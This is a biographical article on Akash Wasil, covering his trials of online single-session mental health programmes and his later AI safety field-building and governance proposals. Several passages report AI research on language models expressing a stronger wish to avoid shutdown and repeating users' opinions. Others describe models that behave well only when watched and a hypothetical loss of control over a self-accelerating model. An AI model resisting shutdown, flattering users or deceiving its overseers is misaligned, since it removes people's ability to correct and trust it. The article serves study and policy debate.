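# Akash Wasil: from digital mental health research to AI governance

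## Career in outline and research on digital mental health

Akash Wasil is an AI policy researcher who trained in clinical psychology. As a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), Wasil designed and tested short online programmes for depression and anxiety. In 2022 Wasil left that work for AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. Wasil at first mostly recruited and advised newcomers to the field. From 2023 Wasil worked on AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people develop and use AI. Much of Wasil's writing since then is about what governments should require of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

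Most of the biographical facts come from profiles that Wasil or an employer wrote. The psychology research is easier to check, because other teams have since run their own trials of Wasil's main programme.

Wasil holds a BA from Harvard and was a PhD student at Penn with funding from the US National Science Foundation, according to *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows*, a notice from TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. *Akash Wasil*, a contributor page on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, identifies the funding as a Graduate Research Fellowship. Wasil also spent a summer as a research fellow at the Happier Lives Institute, a non-profit that looks for cost-effective ways to raise happiness. Both profiles describe Wasil as a former student, and neither lists a completed doctorate.

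### The case for a single online session

Wasil's research started from the problem that far more people need therapy than therapists can see, and moving appointments to video does not increase the number of therapists. Wasil, Taylor and colleagues (2021) argued in *Promoting Graduate Student Mental Health During COVID-19* that self-guided online programmes could reach some of the people therapists cannot see, since they need no staff, cost little or nothing to distribute and can be rewritten for a new situation in days or weeks.

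Wasil's review of popular apps for depression, anxiety and well-being, *Is There an App for That?*, appeared in *Cognitive and Behavioral Practice* in 2022 and is listed in Exaly's *Akash R Wasil Ab* (2024). The weak point of mental health apps was that people stopped using them. The graduate student paper reports that most keep only about 4% of their users after 15 days, and many have no active monthly users. Clinical trials hide this drop-off because researchers often pay participants to keep going. Popular apps also contained little material with good evidence behind it.

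A single-session intervention, a programme that the user completes in one sitting, avoids this problem because nobody has to come back. Wasil and colleagues also cited a meta-analysis in which single sessions did about as well as months of psychotherapy, though they conceded that most of the research on online sessions concerned children and adolescents. The evidence on depression was weaker than that comparison suggests. A 2017 meta-analysis of single sessions for young people found a clear effect on anxiety but a small and statistically non-significant one on depression.

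### What a COMET user does

Wasil's main contribution was COMET, the Common Elements Toolbox, which Wasil built at Penn with the psychologist Robert DeRubeis and others, starting in September 2019. "Common elements" are procedures that recur in the manuals for treatments with good trial evidence. COMET combines two of them from cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and action, with two exercises from positive psychology.

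In the behavioural activation module, the user lists some activities that are pleasant and some that give a sense of accomplishment, picks one to do more often, and writes a plan covering when and where to do it, whom to tell, and how to get past likely obstacles. Cognitive restructuring starts with an example about someone else. In the graduate student version, the example is Gwen, a fictional student who has lost her routine in quarantine and is angry with herself about it. The user writes down the facts of Gwen's situation, the beliefs she might have formed about it, ways to challenge those beliefs, and how she might feel afterwards, with a model answer after each step. The user then goes through the same four steps with a distressing situation of their own.

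In the gratitude exercise, the user writes down three good things from the past two days, why each one mattered and how to make it more likely to happen again, then looks around and notes things to appreciate. Later versions added a self-compassion exercise, in which the user writes themselves a kind letter, as if to a friend, and a few sentences to read when feeling self-critical (Lambert, Loades and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating the Efficacy of the Web-Based Common Elements Toolbox (COMET) Single-Session Interventions*).

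### First results among students

When COVID-19 closed the campus in March 2020, the team was about to start a randomised trial with undergraduates. They took two weeks to adapt COMET for graduate and professional students and sent it by official email to roughly 3,000 of them. University deans had worried about the length, so each student got two of the three modules then available, chosen at random. Students were not paid.

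In one week, 263 students began the programme and 189 finished, a completion rate of 72%. The median completion time was 39 minutes, including questionnaires. About 30% of finishers screened positive for likely depression and 42% for likely anxiety, and these students rated the programme as highly as the others did. The modules were rated acceptable by 93% and helpful by 88%, though only 24 of the 74 students who dropped out gave any ratings.

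The team also asked students some questions both before and after the session. Students' sense that they could control their own reactions to events rose by 0.36 standard deviations, and they expected the pandemic to harm their quality of life somewhat less. Their confidence in handling the changes to daily life stayed about the same. Wasil and colleagues wanted to offer help quickly, so they used no control group and did no follow-up. Students who have just spent forty minutes on any exercise may well report feeling more in control, so although the study is good evidence that students would use COMET, it is weak evidence that COMET helped them.

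The same group ran the first randomised trial, which Joshua Steinberg, Wasil and DeRubeis presented at a 2022 convention of behavioural therapists. Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, lists what appears to be the same trial, with sites at Penn and Harvard, Wasil as principal investigator and DeRubeis as study director. The comparison group got a programme on study skills, which was a demanding choice because students in both groups put in effort and could expect some benefit. *Efficacy of an Unguided, Digital Single-Session Intervention for Internalizing Symptoms* (Lorenzo-Luaces and Howard, 2023) gives the trial's results for depression as a standardized mean difference of 0.20 in COMET's favour at 4 weeks and 0.17 at 12 weeks. This measure is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores, which makes trials with different questionnaires comparable.

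An effect of 0.20 means that the average COMET user scored 0.20 standard deviations better than the control average. If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, the average user did better than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the programme had no effect. Under the same assumption, a randomly chosen COMET student would have a better score than a randomly chosen control student about 56% of the time. By 12 weeks, the 58% figure had fallen to 57%.

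### What other teams found

Lorenzo-Luaces and Howard ran a much larger trial without Wasil or DeRubeis, although Lorenzo-Luaces had published with DeRubeis before. They recruited 828 Americans who reported a past or present mental health condition through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They gave 409 participants COMET immediately and had the other 419 wait eight weeks for it. The trial had enough participants to detect a difference of 0.20.

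The trial found almost no benefit from COMET. Among people who completed their assigned condition, the difference in depression was 0.06 in COMET's favour after two weeks and 0.03 after eight. There was no reliable difference in anxiety, well-being, daily functioning or emotion regulation either, and restricting the analysis to people with worse symptoms did not change the result. Carelessness probably does not explain this, since about 93% of the COMET group finished the programme and the researchers found that nearly all the typed answers were genuine attempts at the exercises. The confidence interval for depression at two weeks just reaches 0.20, so the result does not flatly contradict the student trial, but a larger effect is unlikely.

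On average, the workers also agreed that they were satisfied with COMET, but they improved no more than the people on the waiting list. This weakens the graduate student study, because its evidence was mostly high ratings and high completion.

Lambert and colleagues, a British team led from the University of Bath, tested COMET with students again. They randomly assigned 239 students to COMET and 229 to fill in extra questionnaires. In the COMET group, 89% finished. At two weeks, COMET users had slightly better well-being (effect size 0.24), less depression (0.23) and less stress (0.37), with no difference in anxiety. But only 147 of the 468 students answered the two-week survey and 118 the four-week one, although the team had calculated that it needed 378. A software fault had also stopped the follow-up surveys from going out for a while. When the researchers estimated the missing answers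 statistically, the two-week gap in depression shrank from 1.31 points to 0.53 on a 27-point scale and was no longer significant.

Lambert and colleagues write that the gains had disappeared by four weeks. That is roughly right for stress, where the gap halved. The gap in depression was slightly larger at four weeks (1.39 points), but it was no longer statistically significant because fewer people answered. Three-quarters of the sample was missing by then, so the trial cannot show how long the benefit lasts. Some students also complained about the length of this version, which took 60 to 75 minutes including questionnaires.

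A later multi-site trial, *An Online Wellness Intervention for Internalizing Symptoms in College Students*, had more encouraging results. It compared COMET with a waiting list among 453 undergraduates and found differences of 0.24 for depression and 0.30 for anxiety. But the students also got online support to keep practising the skills, so the trial is weaker evidence about the effect of a single session alone. Together, the trials suggest a benefit of around 0.2 for students and little or none for paid online workers. Lorenzo-Luaces and Howard suspect that the workers are harder to treat; 83% of their sample had taken antidepressants at some point.

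### Kenya and India

Wasil's other long collaboration was in Kenyan secondary schools, with Tom Osborn and Katherine Venturo-Conerly of the Shamiri Institute in Nairobi and John Weisz of Harvard. Their programme, Shamiri ("thrive" in Kiswahili), teaches that people can change through effort, that noticing good things helps, and that people can act on their values. It avoids discussing mental illness, which is heavily stigmatised in Kenya.

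The version closest to COMET was a single session on a school's computers. Osborn, Rodriguez and colleagues, with Wasil as third author, tested it on 103 students at a boarding school outside Nairobi in *Single-Session Digital Intervention for Adolescent Depression, Anxiety, and Well-Being* (2020). Students took part in groups of 18 or fewer because only 18 computers had an internet connection. Two weeks later, depression had fallen by 0.50 standard deviations more than in a study-skills group, but anxiety, well-being and happiness showed no significant difference. An effect that large would put the average user ahead of 69% of the control group, which is better than most face-to-face therapy for young people achieves. The result warrants some suspicion because it comes from one school and a two-week follow-up. A government ban on activities outside the curriculum ruled out a longer one.

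The stronger evidence is for the in-person version, in which young people with ten hours of training led groups for an hour a week over four weeks. Osborn, Venturo-Conerly and colleagues, in *Effect of Shamiri Layperson-Provided Intervention vs Study Skills Control Intervention* (2021), randomised 413 students with raised symptoms in four schools. Depression fell by 0.35 more than in the study-skills group by the end of the programme and by 0.45 more at seven months, although the team could then find only 223 of the students. Wasil was eighth of the paper's fourteen authors, who also included Jessica Schleider, a specialist in single-session interventions, and Christine Wasanga of Kenyatta University. *Testing the effects of the Shamiri Intervention and its components* (Venturo-Conerly, Osborn and colleagues, 2021), whose authors included Wasil, Wasanga and Weisz, set out the plan for a five-arm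 trial to find out which parts of the programme are effective.

Penn ran a COMET trial in India that compared college students using the program with a waiting list. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the trial, *Evaluating an Online Wellness Intervention for Indian College Students*, as completed. Wasil also published on what Indian students thought would improve mental health on campus.

### Small effects at almost no cost

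One objection to COMET is that its effects are too small to matter. Lorenzo-Luaces and Howard cite an estimate that a depression treatment becomes clinically meaningful at a difference of about 0.24. The first student trial fell short of that threshold, the British trial narrowly missed it even at two weeks, and only the multi-site trial reached it.

Defenders, including Lambert and colleagues, answer that the programme costs almost nothing per additional user, so even a slight benefit can add up across a large population. Wasil also worked on the economics. Another list of his publications, Dissemin's *Akash Wasil*, includes an economic evaluation of an online single session for Kenyan adolescents. For the in-person alternative, Kacmarek, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Costs and cost-effectiveness of Shamiri, a brief, layperson-delivered intervention for Kenyan adolescents*, put the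 cost at $15.17 per student, and at between $48 and $173 for each additional student who improved reliably. That is cheap for therapy, but unlike a web page, Shamiri needs a leader, a supervisor and bus fares for every new group.

The reply holds only if the small effect is real and lasts, and the newest evidence gives reason for doubt. *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, tested twelve programmes of about ten minutes each on 7,505 American adults with raised depressive symptoms. COMET, which is longer, was not among them. Nearly all the programmes improved people's outlook immediately afterwards. Four weeks later, only two had reduced depression more than the control condition, and neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The average advantage was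 0.07 standard deviations, which would place the typical user ahead of about 53% of the control group.

Few people may start a digital programme even when it is widely offered. In the spring of 2020, about one in eleven of the Penn students invited by official email began COMET, although it was free and they were coping with a pandemic.

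## Building the AI safety field, 2022 to early 2023

According to Wasil's TechCongress profile, Wasil turned from mental health research to technology policy and national security after learning about trends in frontier AI progress. The profile doesn't mention the first stage of this move, when Wasil recruited and advised newcomers to AI safety, which people in the field call field-building.

Wasil did much of this work in public, on two websites. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI where many safety researchers post ideas and argue over them in the comments. The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Wasil signed posts on both as "Akash", and LessWrong now shows the account as Orpheus16. There is little doubt that the account is his, because LessWrong lists a November 2022 post under Orpheus16,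 OliviaJ and Thomas Larsen, and the authors give their names in the text as Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez.

Some of the posts advised newcomers to alignment research, the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Others reported interviews with established researchers. Wasil and Jimenez also held a one-day strategy retreat with a few people from AI companies.

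### The AI Alignment Awards

In late 2022 Wasil and Jimenez launched the AI Alignment Awards, a pair of research contests that offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. They expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. The contests were aimed mainly at people who had never done alignment research, and a first entry could be as short as 500 words.

One contest was on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In the standard example, researchers trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI ran past it to the far end. The other contest was on corrigibility, which means that a system does not resist when people correct it or switch it off. This is hard to guarantee because a system can usually achieve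 more of its goal by staying on, whatever the goal is.

Some machine learning researchers disliked how the contests were set up. One said the four judges had only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference between them, and predicted that outsiders would see a movement with hundreds of thousands of dollars and no senior researcher willing to endorse its ideas. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another AI safety prize, agreed. The organisers replied that the contests were for newcomers, and that nobody had yet defined either problem clearly enough to set precise judging criteria. The reply was fair as far as newcomers were concerned, but it did not improve the contests' standing with other people.

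The contests drew 118 entries. Seven won main prizes worth $61,000 in total, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, which Wasil posted in July 2023.

The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for work on shutdown. Thornley proved two theorems which imply, roughly, that the more useful an agent is, the more situations in which it will try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. The theorems rest on several assumptions, and Thornley judged that the best one for designers to give up was completeness, the assumption that an agent facing two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, even when one option becomes slightly better. Such an agent should have no reason to interfere with the button.

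Maximilian Snyder ($11,000) proved that two reasonable-looking requirements conflict. Under the first, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should take the one with the higher expected payoff. Under the second, if one action pays more than another both when shutdown happens and when it does not, the agent should take it, whatever the action does to the chance of shutdown. The conflict shows up with four actions, here with payoffs made up for illustration:

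| Action | Chance of shutdown | Payoff if shut down | Payoff if not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first requirement means the agent prefers A to B and C to D. The second means it prefers B to C and D to A. Its preferences are therefore circular. Anyone who proposes a solution to the shutdown problem has to say which requirement it breaks.

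Elliot Nelson received $6,000 for a proposal to make shutdown useful to an agent, which may accept being switched off if it is unsure of its true objective and expects people to correct its beliefs and put it back to work. Ethan Perez and three colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions for other language models. Larger models more often repeated the user's opinion back, and more training on human feedback made models express a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. The entry won $6,000, which went to the three colleagues because Perez was an adviser to the contests.

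The entries on goal misgeneralization were more tentative. Thane Ruthenis ($11,000) argued that a system in training tends to learn to pursue something that normally leads to the intended goal rather than the goal itself, much as evolution gave humans love for their children and not a wish to spread their genes. Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa ($6,000) wanted to explain an agent's behaviour through a chain of ever simpler circuits, the last small enough to check completely. Paul de Font-Reaulx ($5,000) argued that people can predict each other's preferences because they value most things as means to other things, and that an AI system might learn to do the same. John Wentworth, one of the judges, praised Ruthenis's grasp of the problem but did not find the proposal particularly promising, and he saw little technical development in de Font-Reaulx's paper.

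Even the choice of corrigibility as the target was open to dispute. Ryan Carey, commenting on Akash's (2023) copy of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed to a forthcoming paper which argues that corrigibility is not quite what a safety guarantee needs and proposes "shutdown instructability" instead.

### The argument for buying time

The contests were meant to bring people into technical research, but Wasil had meanwhile come to think that many of the people already doing it should work on something else. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued for this on 5 November 2022 in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. A few months earlier, they had nearly always told technical people to work on the core of the alignment problem. Now they wanted about half of alignment researchers, up from roughly 20%, and about 30% of field-builders to work on delaying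 dangerous AI.

They assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years, and that existing alignment methods would probably fail. If so, the field needed more time, and delaying AGI would give every researcher more of it. A reader called Emrik calculated when working on delay would be better than doing research. If N researchers each do one unit of work a year, someone who spends a year on research adds one unit, while someone who spends the year achieving a delay of d years adds N × d units. Delay is therefore the better choice whenever d is greater than 1/N. Readers of Akash's (2022) copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum put the number of alignment researchers at about 300, in which case a year's effort would only have to delay AGI by more than about 29 hours. If just 30 of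 them were advancing the field, as another reader guessed, the delay would have to be more than about 12 days.

The authors then argued that an average researcher gains even more from this trade. They thought the best alignment researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, and that skill at buying time varied less. A median researcher who bought an extra year would therefore give it to people who could use it far better. The authors thought researchers who had a chance of being among the best should stay where they were, but admitted that it was extremely hard to tell who among the top 10% of junior researchers would turn out to be exceptional.

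They also wanted the extra time to come just before AGI, when the field would be larger, understand the problem better, and be able to study systems close to the dangerous ones. Researchers might also have AI assistants by then, which they thought could make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable. In a footnote they estimated that an hour spent buying time would yield the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 hours of research, though they were already revising the calculation.

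Their main examples were meetings between safety researchers and AI company staff, papers that demonstrate theoretical worries in real systems, and a project led by Beth Barnes to develop model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. If such a test revealed dangerous behaviour, a company might hold a model back, and a striking enough result might make several companies slow down. A week later Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022) added more examples in *Ways to buy time*, including safety standards for companies and attempts to break the alignment methods that companies planned to rely on. They thought one or two very good teams could organise all the coordination events the field needed, while five or more teams could usefully work on demonstrating alignment failures.

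### Objections and replies

Emrik's arithmetic doesn't establish whether a typical person can buy 29 hours or would lose time by trying. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, feared they would lose time. He argued that people who hear how powerful AGI will be often want to help build it, and that a community that spent most of its time on advocacy would be tempted to exaggerate and would stop thinking clearly. Habryka counted buying time among the best uses of his own career, but he feared thousands of people attempting it at once. In the follow-up post, Orpheus16 and colleagues agreed with many of these concerns and asked readers to understand them deeply before starting.

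Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on AI alignment, and only two gave an argument that was not clearly flawed. They commonly had no good answer to the objection that current chat models mostly did what users wanted and larger ones might continue to. Mass outreach would then spread bad arguments, and Shah did not want to rely on a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" to slow AI down. Another commenter replied that researchers rarely practise making the case and could perhaps learn in one to three months. That may be right, but it is a better argument for training a small group than for moving a third of the field. Shah thought most of the remaining ideas were good, but that safety teams inside the companies were already better placed to carry them out.

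On the Forum, the commenter Linch pointed out that perhaps 30,000 people were working to make AI more capable, about a hundred for every alignment researcher. Emrik answered that this number affects research and delay equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. Linch disagreed and seems to have the stronger argument, because companies would gladly adopt a cheap safety method, whereas a request to stop building goes against their interests, and more people have to be persuaded as the industry grows.

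Slowing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also risked letting a less careful developer overtake them. Larsen and colleagues guessed that the three led by more than six months and argued that shared practices such as outside audits could spread to new companies. They acknowledged the trade-off, and Larsen considered it the strongest argument against their position.

Jan Kulveit, another safety researcher, complained that the authors had reinvented AI governance without learning what people in that field already thought. They had conceded that they knew little about governance and even less about government. The criticism that best anticipated Wasil's next work came from a commenter called Mau, who argued that antitrust law might forbid AI companies from agreeing to slow down together, and that if one company refused to cooperate, only a government could make it.

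In January 2023 Wasil moderated a discussion between Larsen and Wentworth and published an edited transcript. Wentworth complained that efforts to persuade AI companies were poorly targeted. He argued that someone who wants a company to stop publishing its advances should find out who makes that decision and talk to that person, just as someone selling hospital software should find out who decides on purchases at each hospital. He thought persuading random employees might do some good, but very little per hour. Larsen accepted the principle but thought OpenAI, with perhaps a hundred staff, was small enough for good ideas to reach its leaders. He imagined an ordinary engineer who notices during training that a model is rapidly becoming superhuman, stops the run and alerts the leadership, after which OpenAI and DeepMind both pause.

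Wentworth doubted that organisations of that size act so sensibly, because staff do whatever earns them pay and promotion. He argued that if products needed to pass a safety test before release, teams would learn to pass the test. He thought a promise not to publish advances would be easier to enforce, since anyone can see when a company breaks it. He also brought up Elon Musk, who became worried about AI early and responded by helping to found OpenAI. Larsen granted that raising alarm can backfire. Wasil wrote afterwards that the debates had improved all three authors' thinking about buying time.

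### Proposals or political support

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Wasil on balance favoured a pause enforced on every frontier developer, at least in the United States, but was less sure about one that only a few companies joined. A pause would give people time to improve model evaluations, prepare more ambitious demands and build a larger coalition. Wasil worried most that other developers would catch up in the meantime and make the race worse, though they might also take the pause as a sign of coming regulation and stay out of the race.

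The letter soon became evidence in a debate about what was holding AI governance back. In May, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI and a judge in Wasil's contests, published *AGI safety career advice* (Ngo, 2023), which gave guidance to people entering the field. In the comments, a reader suggested that the problem was a lack of public support. Ngo thought the real shortage was of good concrete proposals, and that support would grow anyway as companies released more powerful systems. Wasil thought both were lacking but was more excited about work on political support, partly because fewer people were doing it.

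Ngo answered that a call to make companies pass safety tests is not enough to rally support, because someone has to describe the tests. Ngo added that the recent leap in AI had already produced a great deal of political will "for free", and that the best the field could do with it was a deeply flawed pause proposal. Wasil replied that the field had also lacked relationships with policymakers, some of whom could help turn ideas into workable rules.

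Wasil sketched four levels of concreteness to locate the disagreement. Level 1 is only a goal, such as not building AGI that escapes human control. Level 2 adds loose ideas, such as monitoring compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) or replacing national projects with a single international one. Level 3 is a definite policy with details missing, such as a licence for models above an unspecified training threshold. Level 4 includes the threshold and a draft of the forms that companies would fill in. Wasil believed that many laws start at level 2 or a little above and leave an agency to work out the rest, so campaigners need not wait for level 3 or 4. Wasil held this view loosely, mostly from reading and talking to experts, and gave no examples of such laws in the exchange.

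The dispute has continued. *Best practices already exist*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the main thing lacking is political will and cites estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies made roughly their present effort, and at about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. In reply, Greenblatt wrote that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction in risk, and that much would depend on how well governments and companies implemented the measures.

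## Proposals for governing advanced AI

Wasil thought campaigners could start before anyone had worked out a detailed policy, but he also spent much of 2023 and 2024 writing policy proposals. These cover who should have to prove that a model is safe, how the US government should prepare for an AI emergency, and how countries could limit AI training and detect violations by one another.

### The burden of proof

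In April 2023 Wasil argued that before releasing a model, AI developers should have to give evidence that it is safe to a government body or a government-approved one, as drug companies must do with the US Food and Drug Administration. He criticised the assumption, common among people who worked on model evaluations, that a company may release a model as long as outside testers have found nothing wrong with it.

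Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, turned this idea into a scheme for regulators. Wasil's co-authors were Joshua Clymer, David Krueger, Emily Dardaman, Simeon Campos and Evan Murphy. Under their scheme, a regulator lists categories of risk and sets a maximum probability for each, and a developer has to make a positive case that its work stays below every maximum. Their example figures are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons or a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They describe several kinds of technical evidence, and are frank about how far each had got by 2024:

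| Evidence | What the developer would show | State of the method in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's outputs stay safe across many varied inputs, including deliberate attacks | Current systems were highly vulnerable to attack |
| Cognitive, from experiments | Developers can predict what the model will do in new situations, and can detect hidden deception | Research on model internals had produced nothing that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case |
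| Cognitive, from theory | A formal argument, which others can verify, about how the model works inside | Nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately |
| Developmental | The training process, code or hardware has proven safety properties | Nobody had yet found a way to build powerful AI like this |

The developer would also need to show that it runs its organisation well. It would have to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft, have a plan for sudden dangers that includes government officials as well as its own leaders, and maintain a good safety culture. Inspectors could assess that culture through site visits, staff interviews and a review of past decisions, much as international teams do at nuclear plants.

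If a new model gave no dangerous answers to 1,000 varied requests for help with a biological weapon, it would pass under a "no evidence of danger" rule. But a model that answers dangerously 0.3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing, because 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.05. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 300,000 tests with no dangerous answers.

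A model that behaves well only when it infers that someone is watching could pass 300,000 tests, so Wasil and colleagues suggest also testing the developer's tools for inspecting models. An examiner could prepare 100 models that give identical answers, train some of them to be deceptive, and ask the developer to identify those from their internal workings. A developer that can't do this has no good evidence that its own model is honest.

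The probabilities are hard to use, partly because the paper does not specify whether 1 in 100,000 applies to a year, a model or a whole company. If 50 models each carried that risk independently, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000. The approach comes from nuclear safety, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can work that out because they know how the parts of a reactor fail. Most of the table above lists ways in which AI developers lack such knowledge.

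Critics had raised this problem as soon as Wasil made the proposal in 2023. They said that if nobody can prove an AI system is safe, a rule requiring proof is a ban on AI development. They also said a looser version might reward companies with large compliance departments, or make developers prove something narrow that has little to do with safety. Wasil denied that the proposal amounted to a ban, but agreed that nobody yet had concrete answers about what evidence would be enough. He thought governments should err on the side of caution until somebody did.

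The critics seem right that a strict regulator applying the 2024 standard would have had to refuse the most capable systems. This would not have troubled Wasil much, since by January 2024 he thought the safest path included a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The main disagreement is about whether such a halt would be acceptable. The standard is less drastic for weaker systems, because a developer can more plausibly argue that a model could not cause a catastrophe.

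Another critic worried that passing outside tests might become the official definition of safety, even though catching a deceptive model could be harder than training an honest one. Wasil replied that regulators should also accept evidence about how a developer trained its model, and the 2024 paper treats such evidence as a separate category.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a debate over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Those who prefer to regulate uses fear that licences and technical standards would stop developers from experimenting. Those who prefer to regulate models answer that the burden would fall on a few developers and leave everyone else free to use AI as they see fit. Affirmative safety fits that answer fairly well, since it applies only to high-risk systems, but it would also put those few developers under the heaviest burden proposed short of a ban.

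### The companies' own policies

Wasil's main target was the voluntary policies that companies were writing for themselves. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Wasil, both then at the campaign group Control AI, addressed the governments about to meet at the UK AI Safety Summit. They criticised "responsible scaling policies", in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and how it will respond. They objected that such a policy treats a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, and that no list of tests could cover every danger. A company could also set its policy aside if, in its own judgement, a less careful competitor posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know what safeguards its most advanced category of systems would need.

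Their complaint that these policies required no concrete commitments was overstated. Wasil and colleagues themselves reported eight months later that Anthropic had promised not to develop its next category of systems until its security could probably keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model weights.

Wasil judged OpenAI's Preparedness Framework more favorably in January 2024. He liked that OpenAI named conditions under which it would pause, gave examples of its tests and committed to emergency drills. He also found the framework better written than Anthropic's policy, which he thought had a corporate style and gave policymakers the impression that everything was under control. He thought there was about an 80% chance that policymakers would find OpenAI's document clearer, though he conceded that this might be a matter of taste.

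His criticisms of the framework's content matter more. OpenAI promised to add safeguards to a dangerous model before releasing it, but did not say what would count as enough. On a loose reading, it could keep adjusting the model until its testers could no longer get a weapon design out of it, and then release it. The framework also let OpenAI internally use a model rated "high" for autonomy, meaning one already able to do significant parts of AI research. Wasil feared that this could make AI progress accelerate out of control before anything reached the public. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supports his concern in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), arguing that internal use can itself pose unacceptable risks and that thieves may want an unreleased model.

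Wasil also wanted the head of OpenAI's preparedness team and the chair of its safety advisory group to be able to veto a model. A commenter pointed out that this power would affect who gets the job, because a company might fill a powerful post with someone less inclined to look for problems. That concern is fair for any internal check, and it supports Wasil's broader view that the decision should not rest with the company.

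By 2026 lawmakers had moved some way in this direction. Illinois passed the first state law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Affirmative safety would go further than audits by making permission to proceed depend on the evidence. By contrast, a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). That would put the burden of proof on the government, an arrangement Wasil had been arguing against since 2023.

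### Preparing for an emergency

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Everett Smith, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock examined whether the US government would know what to do with clear evidence of danger from AI. They worked through three hypothetical crises and asked at each step who in the government would notice, whom they would tell and what anyone could do.

In the first crisis, a company has a model that speeds up its AI research tenfold. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the leadership refuses because a less careful rival might catch up. Staff approve ideas from the model that they no longer understand, including ideas for controlling the model itself, and within days or months they lose control of it. The authors want the government to step in before this acceleration begins. Once it notices the warning signs, it should halt development, secure the model's weights and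 bring together AI and security experts within 48 hours.

In the second crisis, a company has paused work on a similar model until it has better safeguards. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues the work without those safeguards. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights because its tests suggest that the safeguards work. A few months later, someone finds a cheap way around them, and people use the model to help make biological weapons. Nobody can take back weights that others already have, so the paper focuses on prevention in both cases.

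The paper identifies weaknesses at every stage. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report the results of their safety tests, but a developer who noticed something alarming during training, outside a formal test, did not have to tell anyone. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to alert, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security threat. Even if the warning reached the right people, they would have had few plans to follow.

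Most of the ten recommendations address one of these failures. Officials would interview researchers at the leading companies regularly, perhaps every month, and place inspectors inside the companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants. A hotline with trained staff would take reports from worried employees. A new emergency office would forecast dangerous abilities, write response plans and have a direct line to the president. Agencies would rehearse the plans. Miotti and Wasil had suggested one such rehearsal the year before, in which the government and OpenAI would practise withdrawing ChatGPT for a few minutes.

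The new office was modeled on the White House's pandemic office, which Wasil discussed in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* in Georgetown Security Studies Review. That office looks at biological threats as a whole, sorts out which agency does what, advises on international cooperation, runs drills and reports to the president. Wasil also described where the comparison fails. Scientists understand germs much better than frontier AI, and dangerous biological research happens in regulated laboratories, while technology companies build AI in a culture of moving fast. AI threats are also more varied, and some come from systems not yet built.

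Wasil and his co-authors argue that preparing for emergencies has an advantage over other AI policies, because officials don't have to agree on how likely a disaster is and companies can innovate as before. This is true of hotlines, drills and response plans, which would be worth having even if the chance of a crisis were small, but not of everything in the paper. They also suggest that the government could forbid companies to publish the weights of some models and make them keep others in data centres cut off from outside networks. Those measures would affect companies, and to justify them a government would need some idea of how likely a disaster is.

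The paper proposed strengthening federal reporting duties, but these ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That same month, METR was still calling for tests earlier in development, better forecasts, made before training starts, of a model's capabilities, and much stronger protection for whistleblowers. The paper's proposals on detection largely overlap with these recommendations.

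### A cap on training compute

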